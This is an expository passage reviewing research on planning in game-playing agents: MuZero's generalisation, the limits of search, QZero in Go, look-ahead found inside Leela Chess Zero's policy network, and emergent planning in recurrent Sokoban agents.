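*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an agent that plans copes better with change than one that acts from habit. It looked at two kinds of change. The first was unseen levels, which have a new layout or appearance but the same rules and rewards. The second was unseen tasks, in which the world stays the same but something else is rewarded.

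To test performance on unseen levels, the researchers used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels and include CoinRun. They trained MuZero on 500 levels of each game and compared it with a model-free agent that learned to predict the return from each action (Q-learning). Both agents used the same code, network architecture and method of replaying old experience. On new levels, the Q-learning agent averaged 0.36 and MuZero averaged 0.50, with scores scaled so that 1 is the maximum.

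Planning accounts for only part of that difference. When Anand and colleagues gave the Q-learning agent a model like MuZero's and trained it to predict five steps ahead, but did not use the model to plan, the agent's score rose to 0.45. Almost two-thirds of MuZero's advantage thus came from learning to predict, which presumably improved the network's internal representation of the game.

Anand and colleagues improved MuZero's score further by adding self-supervised losses, which train the model on observations as well as on rewards, values and policies. Training MuZero to reconstruct the screen raised its score to 0.57. A contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell real future frames from unrelated ones, raised it to 0.63, and training the model to predict its own later hidden states raised it to 0.64. These losses barely helped with only ten training levels but helped a great deal with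 100 or more, where agents that had done equally well in training differed on new levels.

Images decoded from the hidden states suggest a reason. In Chaser, plain MuZero captured the character's current position precisely but not its future positions, while the version trained on reconstruction could predict the position several steps ahead. Self-supervision might therefore help a model track a coin that has moved, although the model could still predict the reward at the wall.

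None of these scores shows whether an agent valued the coin or the wall, because the coin was still at the right-hand end of the new CoinRun levels.

The test on unseen tasks comes closer to changing what an outcome is worth. It used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as picking up or pushing an object. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks, tested them on new ones, and then trained them on the new ones for 10 million steps.

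| Training tasks | Agent | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| 10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| 10 | MuZero with reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| 45 | Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| 45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| 45 | MuZero with reconstruction | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

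MuZero succeeded more often than Q-learning on new tasks, but it still failed more than 70 percent of the time. It also did better than Q-learning on the training tasks, so some of its lead may reflect general skill with the arm. Reconstruction made almost no difference before practice.

The failures are hard to interpret as evidence about goals. Before practice, the agents had no experience of the new reward, and MuZero had only 15 frames of history from which to infer the task. It may have kept pursuing an old outcome, or it may have had too little information to work out what the new task required. Anand and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model may over-represent features that mattered for the old tasks, and that its training data may be too narrow to support planning for new ones.

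To test whether more search at test time would help in unfamiliar surroundings, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. When the search used the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations per move and then dropped sharply. Search helped more when it used the game's real simulator instead, particularly for agents that had seen few mazes. But scores still levelled off well below what an agent trained on the new mazes would achieve, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

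Extra search also did little in the environments where the agents had trained. In the seven environments other than Go, full MuZero beat the same agents without search by 7.4 percentage points. Raising the budget from the 10 to 50 simulations used in training to 625 lowered its performance by a median of 4.7 points. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that more simulations improved MuZero's play in Go, so the effect of extra search depends on the environment.

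### Why search corrects only some errors

If a search gets worse as it gets longer, it must be relying on estimates that become less accurate as it explores more widely. Hamrick and colleagues showed this by replacing MCTS with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy network, examines every move at each depth and picks the one with the highest value. Scores collapsed with any amount of this search. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations can evaluate each action once, but picking the best of the five gave much worse results than following the policy network alone.

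The collapse also occurred with the real simulator, where only errors in the value network could have caused it. That network had learned from games in which the agent seldom made poor moves, and it apparently overrated some positions that such moves lead to. An agent's goal is therefore hard to infer from its value network alone. The network's estimates guide good play when combined with the policy network, but an agent that only maximised them would often reach positions unlike those either network had learned from.

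He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found a similar limit in MuZero's learned model. They trained 20 to 30 agents in each of three environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. In many situations, they compared the total reward the model predicted for every sequence of four actions (eight for the pole) with the total the environment gave. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. In the first two environments, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. They point out that a deeper search won't find a good policy if the model doesn't predict that the policy is good.

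They then tested planning by running MCTS with the policy network's priors and with equal priors for all actions. They replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model so that the results would depend on the model. With equal priors, search worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the other two environments. With the policy's priors, it improved on the policy network in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. In the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that the priors steered the search towards lines of play where the model made smaller errors.

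Planning fails without this guidance because the planner picks plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 1 and the model predicts that exactly. Another 20 unfamiliar plans are each worth 0, but the model's predictions for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will have a higher predicted value than the familiar plan, in which case a planner that picks the highest prediction will get 0 instead of 1.

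The policy prior protects MuZero from such mistakes by keeping its search close to what the policy already does, but this also limits how far search can correct the policy's goals. If a MuZero agent's policy pursues a proxy, and a quite different course of action would earn the real reward, the search can correct the policy only if it tries that course, predicts accurately where it leads, and rates the result correctly. The prior makes the search unlikely to try it, and the model and value network are least reliable when judging actions so unlike the policy's own. Removing the prior would let the search explore the alternative, but would also expose it to many worthless plans that look good by mistake. AlphaZero has the real rules, so it predicts correctly where moves lead, but breadth-first search collapsed even with a real simulator, which suggests that errors in the value network could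 be enough to mislead AlphaZero's search.

The limit matters most once the weights are fixed, because real rewards can still correct the networks during training. Search does correct many ordinary mistakes, as the difference between winning 40 and 72 percent of Go games shows. These are mostly mistakes about how to win, in positions similar to those in training.

The experiments by He and colleagues are also limited, because the environments were small and deterministic and because random play inside the model is a weaker guide than MuZero's value network. In normal use, their agents did substantially better with search than without it throughout training.

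### A Go program trained without search

If search were necessary for learning to play Go well, model-free training should fail at it. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, present QZero, a program that learned the game by self-play with no search and no human games. It has a single network, which gives a Q-value for each of the 361 points on the board and for passing. It turns these values into a policy by applying the softmax function to Q/α, where the constant α is 0.081. After a move that earns reward r and leads to the opponent's position s′, training moves the Q-value of that move towards

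r − Σ π(a′)(Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′))

The sum is the opponent's expected value in the new position, plus a bonus for keeping its play varied. QZero uses only the position its move led to, whereas AlphaZero compares many lines of play before it moves. Because the targets come from the network's own estimates, training from random weights failed. In each of three attempts, the outputs all collapsed to the same value. All three attempts that first used the results of finished games as targets succeeded.

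Liu and Wang trained QZero for five months on seven graphics cards and, based on ratings, describe its strength as comparable to AlphaGo's.

| Player | Search during play | Elo rating given by Liu and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| QZero | No | 2,000–2,100 |
| AlphaGo | No | About 2,200 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| Top human professionals | – | 3,600–3,800 |

So the comparison is with AlphaGo's network alone, not the full system that beat professional players. QZero's rating is also an estimate. The program played people on an online platform until its rank settled at 5 dan, and Liu and Wang converted that rank into an Elo rating. They report no games against AlphaGo or any other program, and ratings from different groups of players may not be on the same scale.

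Comparing QZero with AlphaGo also doesn't test the effect of search in training, because AlphaGo's policy network never imitated a tree search. It learned from 30 million positions in human games and then by REINFORCE. AlphaGo Zero's network did imitate a tree search, and Liu and Wang rate it about 1,000 points above QZero. But that gap doesn't measure the value of search targets either, because the amounts of computation were so different. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate its games, and QZero used one graphics card. Liu and Wang's result shows that model-free training can produce a competent Go network from scratch, but not how good such a network could become, since QZero was still improving steadily when they tested it. The result also doesn't show that QZero plays without planning, since researchers have found planning inside other agents trained without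 search.

Even if the two networks were equally strong, a difference in their preferences would not show the effect of search, because they learned from different rewards. AlphaGo Zero's reward depends only on who wins. QZero's also depends on the margin:

r = ±(5 + 2 log₁₀(1 + margin))

A win by half a point earns 5.35 and a win by 9.5 points earns 7.04, and losses by the same margins earn the negatives of these amounts. Liu and Wang added the second term because earlier Go programs had stopped competing for points once the result was settled. With this reward, a certain win by half a point is worth the same as an 86 percent chance of winning by 9.5 points and a 14 percent chance of losing by half a point. An agent that perfectly maximized QZero's reward would therefore sometimes risk losing the game for a larger margin, unlike one that perfectly maximized AlphaGo Zero's.

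Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026 on rented computers, tried a run that kept the search but changed what the network learned from it. According to study cards that Dwarkesh Patel published with his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Eric Jang*, the program used MCTS to choose its moves in self-play but trained the policy network only on the moves from games it had won. Its win rate against KataGo, a strong open-source program, stopped rising at about 50 percent.

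The cards' explanation is credit assignment. When two equally matched players play 100 games of about 300 moves each, a better move decides perhaps one game and chance decides the rest. Copying the winner's moves then gives the network one useful example among thousands of uninformative ones, whereas training on search results gives it a suggested improvement for every position.

Suppose a program plays two moves equally often in a certain position, and they win 51 and 49 percent of the time. The better move then makes up 51 percent of the examples from won games instead of 50. The program would need about 2,500 wins from that position before this shift was as large as the random variation in the count.

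But the explanation doesn't quite fit the run as described in the cards. If MCTS chose the moves, the won games consisted of moves selected by search, and copying those is also distillation. In the Hex experiments, a network that copied only the selected moves was only slightly weaker than one trained on full visit counts. Discarding the lost games should slow this learning, but it isn't obvious why it would stop it. The cards are a secondhand summary that Patel produced with an AI agent's help, and they omit KataGo's settings and whether Jang's program was searching when it played the test games. Jang's run is therefore weak evidence that a policy needs visit counts to keep improving. A stronger test would train two networks on the same self-play games, one on the visit counts and the other on the winners' moves.

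## Inside networks trained to imitate search

A distilled policy could match a search target by calculating where each move leads or by recognising patterns that usually accompany good moves, and its moves don't reveal which. To find out, researchers have examined the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela network trained by supervised learning on searches that used an earlier Leela network. The network therefore imitated finished searches that it had not helped guide. A slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess without search, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

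The network is a 15-layer transformer that stores 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them in every layer. In each layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square separately. The policy output scores a move from the final numbers for just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. A value output, which shares the same layers, gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

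### Traces of future moves

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one clearly best move. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50 percent and a much smaller network gave each at most 10 percent. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained. Look-ahead should be most useful in such positions, so the results are weak evidence of how the network handles quieter ones.

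In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both sides' moves. If the network looks ahead, information stored on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no rook has moved there yet.

The researchers test this with activation patching. They run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered version, such as one with a pawn removed. They then rerun it on the original, replacing the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered version. If the probability of the correct move falls, that square held information the network was using. Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that greatly changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the small network, so that the test would detect more than simple patterns.

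Patching the landing square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent. The altered square mattered most in the early layers and the first move's landing square mattered most in the last ones, so the information seems to travel from the future move to the present one.

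Ablation, which sets part of a network to zero, revealed one of the routes. An attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections between squares together.

Other heads link squares according to how a piece moves. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles whose solutions ran beyond the third move, they blocked information leaving that move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would be there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore appears to use these heads to compute what a piece could do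 after a future move.

The third line of evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal numbers. Given the square where the first move lands, the probe identified the square where the third move lands with 92 percent accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15 percent on a network with random weights. The accuracy was so high partly because the puzzles had forced lines that Leela solved correctly. A probe shows only that information is present, but patching and ablation show that information on the same square affects the network's choice of move. Together, these tests make a much stronger case for look-ahead than any one of them could.

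The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original collection, the opponent replied by moving to the square the player had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Most effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the single connection in layer 12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each position, so they did not show that the network compares several lines.

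### How far the look-ahead reaches

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the first move in most types of puzzle, but patching that of the seventh had only a small effect. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh they were only slightly more accurate than probes on a random network. The seventh move is the player's fourth, so the look-ahead seems to fade about three of the player's own moves ahead.

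The effect's strength depended on which moves landed on the same square. It was strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else, and weakest when the player's next move landed where the opponent had just moved. This order held for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism for the player's future moves instead of learning a separate one for each distance. The connection in layer 12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in other puzzles.

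To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz needed positions where it gave at least 30 percent probability to each of two first moves and where each move had a clear continuation. Only about 600 of four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, which suggests that the network represents both continuations. But the probabilities must sum to one, so weakening one leading move tends to raise the other, and the network may compare the two lines only through this normalization.

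Cruz says the results cannot show whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. They also cannot be used to test the prediction that built-in search makes internal search less likely, because that would require a similar network trained without search.

### Winning moves that the final layers drop

The logit lens shows which move a network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. It passes the network's internal numbers after that layer to the policy output, leaving out whatever the later layers would add. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapts the method to Leela, whose layers also rescale these numbers, by keeping the later layers' rescaling and removing what they would add.

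The resulting policies play recognisable chess, and they improve with depth. In a tournament between them, the policy after layer 5 (counting from zero) was rated 993 Elo, compared with 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after layer 13. The full network, which has one more layer, reached 2,268.

The network's move preferences shift back and forth across layers, even in puzzles it solves. In one puzzle, the winning knight sacrifice takes the lead after layer 6, loses it after layer 9 to a check that gives away the queen, regains it after layer 11, and loses it again after layer 12 to a rook move. In the final output, the sacrifice has a probability of 88 percent.

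In other puzzles, the network ranks the correct move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using a filter like that of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves in the winning line a probability above 50 percent after the correct first move.

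In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two by giving up the queen for a piece on b1. This move ranks first from layer 8 until the final layer, with a probability of 57 percent after layer 13. The final layer lowers its probability to 36.0 percent, just below the 36.1 percent for a pawn advance that loses the game.

The queen capture had already received 63 percent after layer 0, probably because early layers favour captures of any kind. An intermediate layer can therefore rank the right move highly for a poor reason, such as a general bias towards captures, and a later layer that drops the move is not necessarily discarding a finished calculation. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing tests on the forgotten puzzles to see whether look-ahead was involved.

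All three tests gave patterns like those in solved puzzles, though with somewhat smaller effects. Patching showed that the third move influenced the first in 85.9 percent of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. The network was therefore using look-ahead in most of these positions.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the intermediate layers relied on look-ahead to find the solution. They used 2,068 puzzles that showed look-ahead and in which the correct move still led after layer 13. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 made the move lose its lead in 29.9 percent of the puzzles, and also cutting the matching connection in a layer 13 head raised this to 44.4 percent. When they instead cut each head's most active other connection, the move lost its lead in only 7.5 percent.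 The first two figures are minimums because the information can take other routes. Look-ahead therefore supported the correct move in a large share of cases, but not all.

In 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, the network would still have found the solution if it had stopped after the final layer's attention step, with only the feed-forward step left to run.

### The value output before and after the move

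Sandmann and colleagues also used the network's value output to compare the positions after the correct move and after the move the network chose. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, that output gave the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move.

The value output reflects the win in positions where the winning move has already been played. The policy has to choose one move earlier, and in that position the value output doesn't reflect the win either. The comparison therefore doesn't show that one part of the network detected the win while another part failed to use it.

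| Average estimate | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Win, before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Draw, before the move | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Loss, before the move | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| Win, after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

In the queen sacrifice example, the value output gives Black an 8.3 percent chance of winning before the move and 99.3 percent after it. The policy and value outputs are both pessimistic before the move, although the two can disagree in small solved games.

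Sandmann and colleagues then ran a version of the Bellman check, comparing the value of a position with the values one move later. They weighted each later value by the probability the policy gave to that move. For forgotten puzzles, the weighted average was a 23.0 percent chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6 percent. The correct move accounted for more than half of the 23.0 percent, even though the policy gave it an average probability of only 16.9 percent. The value output's estimate therefore matches the expected result of drawing a move at random from the policy. By the same estimates, a player who always chose the correct move would have a 75.6 percent chance of winning.

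The internal tests show that the network represents the winning line and uses it to some extent, but neither its policy output nor its value output reflects that the line wins. This evidence does not establish that the network knows it has a win and declines to play it.

### A learned preference for safe play

In 87.3 percent of forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one. Part of this pattern probably comes from how the puzzles were selected, because intermediate layers often favour checks and captures, so a move that leads in those layers and later loses its lead is likely to be a check or a capture. But in a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues had not filtered for difficulty, 57 percent of forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of solved ones.

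To measure what each layer favours, they used scores from Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess program whose programmers wrote its evaluation rules by hand. One score rates how safe a king is, and another rates the threats a player is making. If c is such a score and π(m) is the probability a layer gives to move m, the layer's preference is

Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Suppose a layer gives 70 percent probability to a move that raises king safety by 20 centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and 30 percent to a move that lowers it by 40. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40, or +2. Over 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favoured moves that made threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

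Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to test whether this shift affects the choice. For each score, they calculated which change to a layer's 768 numbers would most increase the final policy's preference for that score, averaged over ordinary positions. They then added or subtracted a multiple of that change on every square. The best setting, at layer 13, lowered the weight the network gave to reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the share of the 10,000 puzzles solved from 88.6 to 92.5 percent, with 519 newly solved and 129 newly failed. Steering recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles that they had not used to choose the setting.

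This is good evidence that a preference for safe play influences the final choice, but weaker evidence that steering uncovers solutions the network had already found. The correct move in a puzzle is usually aggressive, so a general push towards aggression would help even where look-ahead had found nothing. With the same setting, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before.

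Other results suggest that steering does more than give the network a general push. With steering, the network failed only about 1.5 percent of the puzzles it had previously solved, and random changes of the same size helped much less. A concept such as threats might also just be a proxy for checks and captures. Sandmann and colleagues found that scores that separated these kinds of move more clearly did tend to steer better, but three of their four safety scores worked better than this relationship predicted.

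Steering at layer 2 was almost as effective as steering at layer 13. In the puzzles it recovered, about three-quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds arose in the final layer, and the intermediate layers changed little. This supports the view that the final layer was suppressing the move.

### What the search would have asked for

A distilled policy that avoids a winning sacrifice might have copied its teacher faithfully, in which case the fault would lie in the search target. To check whether Leela's search also avoided such moves, Sandmann and colleagues ran it on every forgotten puzzle with the settings that had produced the network's training data, including root noise.

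The search gave the correct move 93.1 percent of its visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. The final policy gave that move a median probability of 15.9 percent, while the policy after layer 13 gave it 26.2 percent. If these positions had occurred in training, the loss would have pushed the network strongly towards the correct move.

The check distinguishes between two explanations that we could not tell apart from the network's moves alone. The objective did not favor safe play in these positions. The network learned that tendency from other positions and extended it to ones where the search would have chosen differently. Sandmann and colleagues think the puzzle positions most likely never occurred in training. However, the network under study apparently guided the search itself, whereas an earlier network had guided the searches it learned from, so the original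 targets might have differed somewhat.

The search recovers the move because the training settings make it try every move at the root at least once. When it tries the sacrifice, the value output usually rates the resulting position favourably, so the search returns to that move. The target missed the solution in only 49 puzzles, mostly because the value output rated the position after the correct move as losing. These results fit the earlier argument that search removes an error if the network's evaluation improves further down the line, and otherwise keeps it.

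They also show that the value output was wrong about the forgotten puzzles. It learned from games in which the search chose the moves, and a player using the search would nearly always find the win, so an accurate estimate for such games would have been far above 21.6 percent.

The search has to do more work to find the move with the settings for ordinary play. Sandmann and colleagues compared the normal program with a version that took its search priors from the layer 13 policy but kept the normal value output.

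| Search budget (positions) | Forgotten puzzles solved, final policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Here a puzzle counts as solved if the program plays the correct first move. When limited to one position, the program plays the policy's top-ranked move, so the first row describes the distilled policy. By 800 positions, the full system has corrected nearly all of the policy's mistakes, so anyone who judged the policy by the full system's moves would almost entirely miss the tendency.

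The training loss helps explain why the final layer keeps a behavior that makes it fail these puzzles. The final layer raises the cross-entropy with the search target from 1.72 to 2.22 on forgotten puzzles and lowers it from 1.03 to 0.52 on solved ones. These changes are almost equal in size, so the final layer improves the average loss as long as solved puzzles are more common than forgotten ones. In a training set where forgotten positions are very rare, training puts hardly any pressure on the layer to change.

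### How to read the conflict

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network computes correct solutions by look-ahead and that learned preferences for safe play then override them. On this reading, a distilled policy can contain both a planner's method and habits that served the planner's aim during training, and the position determines which of them produces the move. This resembles the shard theorists' account of many influences, each active in particular contexts. Steering weakened the preference for safety but left most solved puzzles solved, which also fits their expectation that one influence can change without the others.

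The network plays many sacrifices correctly, so the preference is not a fixed rule against them. It might be active only in certain kinds of position, or always active but outweighed when the signal from look-ahead is strong enough. The measurements average over thousands of positions and don't distinguish these possibilities.

Another possible explanation is that the network is estimating odds. Most sacrifices are bad and its look-ahead is imperfect, so it gives a promising sacrifice a moderate probability and a solid move a slightly higher one. A mistaken estimate of what the search would choose would then explain the errors without any preference for safety. If hard calculations were the whole explanation, though, errors should be rare when the line is short. But 45.6 percent of forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those, nearly 2,000 positions, are mates in two, which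 require only a very short calculation.

On either interpretation, the distilled policy relies on risk avoidance as a proxy for good search results. The two usually went together in training, but they do not in these puzzles. The policy's disagreements with the search also tend in one direction rather than being random. One would expect this bias if distillation had not fully preserved the search's aim.

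Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they ran their causal tests on only one, and they can't say precisely how the network implements the preference. They measured safety with Stockfish's hand-made scores, which may poorly match the concepts the network uses. The results also don't show how often the same conflict affects ordinary games, because puzzles are unusual positions. Computer analysis selected them from human games, and in each one only one move keeps the player's advantage.

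Even perfect look-ahead would not prove that the policy has a goal. Look-ahead predicts what will happen, whereas pursuing an outcome requires choosing differently when the value of that outcome changes. Leela's input contains the pieces, recent positions and castling rights, but nothing about how the game will be scored. Leela's search could respond to a new score for draws, because the value output separates wins, draws and losses, but the policy output could not.

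Patching could sharpen the earlier test in which a policy receives the value of a draw as an input. Researchers could set a draw value the network had not trained on, take lines that lead to a forced draw, and patch the landing square of the drawing move. Removing the information stored there should make the first move of the line less likely when a draw is better than the alternatives, and more likely when a draw is almost as bad as a loss. A policy that passed would be using its look-ahead to pursue a result, and not just to recognise lines that were good under the scoring used in training.

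## Planning inside networks trained without search

Leela's policy network learned to look ahead by imitating a program that searches. If a network can also learn to plan by trial and error, search targets aren't necessary for planning. The best evidence comes from the puzzle game Sokoban, where researchers have examined the plans of a network trained entirely by model-free reinforcement learning.

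### An agent that benefits from time to think

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent called the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. Its network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one move to the next. The memory is a grid that matches the board, with three layers that each store 32 numbers per square. The network updates all three layers three times before each move, and each update is called a tick. It has a policy output and a value output, but no model of the game to search with. They trained the policy with a policy gradient, using the value output as a baseline for judging whether a result was better than expected.

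After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 percent of new levels. Networks with a planning algorithm's structure built in did worse, and the best of these, which simulates possible futures, solved 84 percent. Guez and colleagues gave trained DRC agents up to ten extra steps at the start of a level, during which their actions had no effect. This improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent, whereas an agent with a fixed response to each board would gain nothing from seeing the same board again.

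Guez and colleagues judge planning by behaviour. They ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly, as a distilled policy ideally would. But behaviour alone can't show whether their DRC network plans or has learned to respond very well without planning.

### Reading the agent's plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the internals of a DRC agent they had trained for 250 million steps. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

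They trained probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each answer is one of the four directions or "never", and depends on what the agent does in the rest of the level. A probe given only one layer's 32 numbers for a square predicted these answers far better than a probe given the board itself. Across the whole board, the predicted pushes usually form routes from boxes to targets.

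Bush and colleagues could watch a plan form by reading these routes after each tick. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the two parts meet, whereas MCTS works only forwards from the present position. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent couldn't have got behind it to push it to the target. Over the next few ticks, the network switched to a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues interpret this switch as evaluation, but their evidence is a set of selected examples, which doesn't show how often such switches happen.

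They then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and others in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short option. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

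| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe patterns | Agent's path, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The random patterns gave widely varying results, and some also diverted the agent often. The probe patterns still worked much better, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the agent's internal plan changed along with its behaviour.

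The network was also examined after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Versions whose plans the probes could decode more accurately tended to gain more from five extra thinking steps. This links the plans to the benefit from extra thinking, although general improvement during training could have contributed to both.

The network revised its plans when walls appeared or disappeared partway through a level. In the terms of the animal experiments, it responded to a change in what its actions would produce, but none of these tests changed what an outcome was worth.

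### Hard levels and the use of time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent for two billion steps and tested it on harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent followed the change 49.3 percent of the time. The figure was 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if the agent followed any of them.

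The agent seemed to resist changes that would have left a box stuck, and when the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, it usually formed a better one. An agent that takes consequences into account would be expected to behave this way. But the researchers changed only the box's current square, and they suggest that conflicting information on other squares may explain some of the resistance.

The agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, even though every step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Its plans improve about 60 percent faster during these circles than during other steps at the same stage of a level. Making the agent think for six steps at the start removes about three-quarters of the early circles. Training therefore seems to have taught the agent to give up a little reward for time to plan.

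Extra thinking time also changes which rewards the agent obtains. The agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for completing the level. It solved some levels only when given six thinking steps. Without those steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early in these levels, which could block the remaining boxes. A longer plan shifted its choice from the nearest reward to the larger, later one, much as a deeper search can.

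### How a route grows and competes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the same agent's planning to particular weights. The network has 96 channels, each storing one number for every square. The researchers identified 59 as path channels, which hold planned routes. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will move right. Erasing the path channels' memory at a single step lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels.

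Planning starts with short segments of route next to boxes and targets. The network's connections extend each segment one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. When a route runs into a wall, it receives a negative number there. The same connections carry that number back along the route, weakening it and letting an alternative grow. If two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

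Taufeeque and colleagues tested the backtracking by making the negative numbers positive. This kept the route from weakening in 85.1 percent of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9 percent in channels for nearer moves. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections that suppress competing routes left both active.

The connections that extend a route encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it, so the network has learned part of a model of the game without being explicitly trained to model it. The researchers found similar structures in four other networks trained from different random starts. In the main network, the competition between routes had developed after 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of training.

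### Levels larger than those in training

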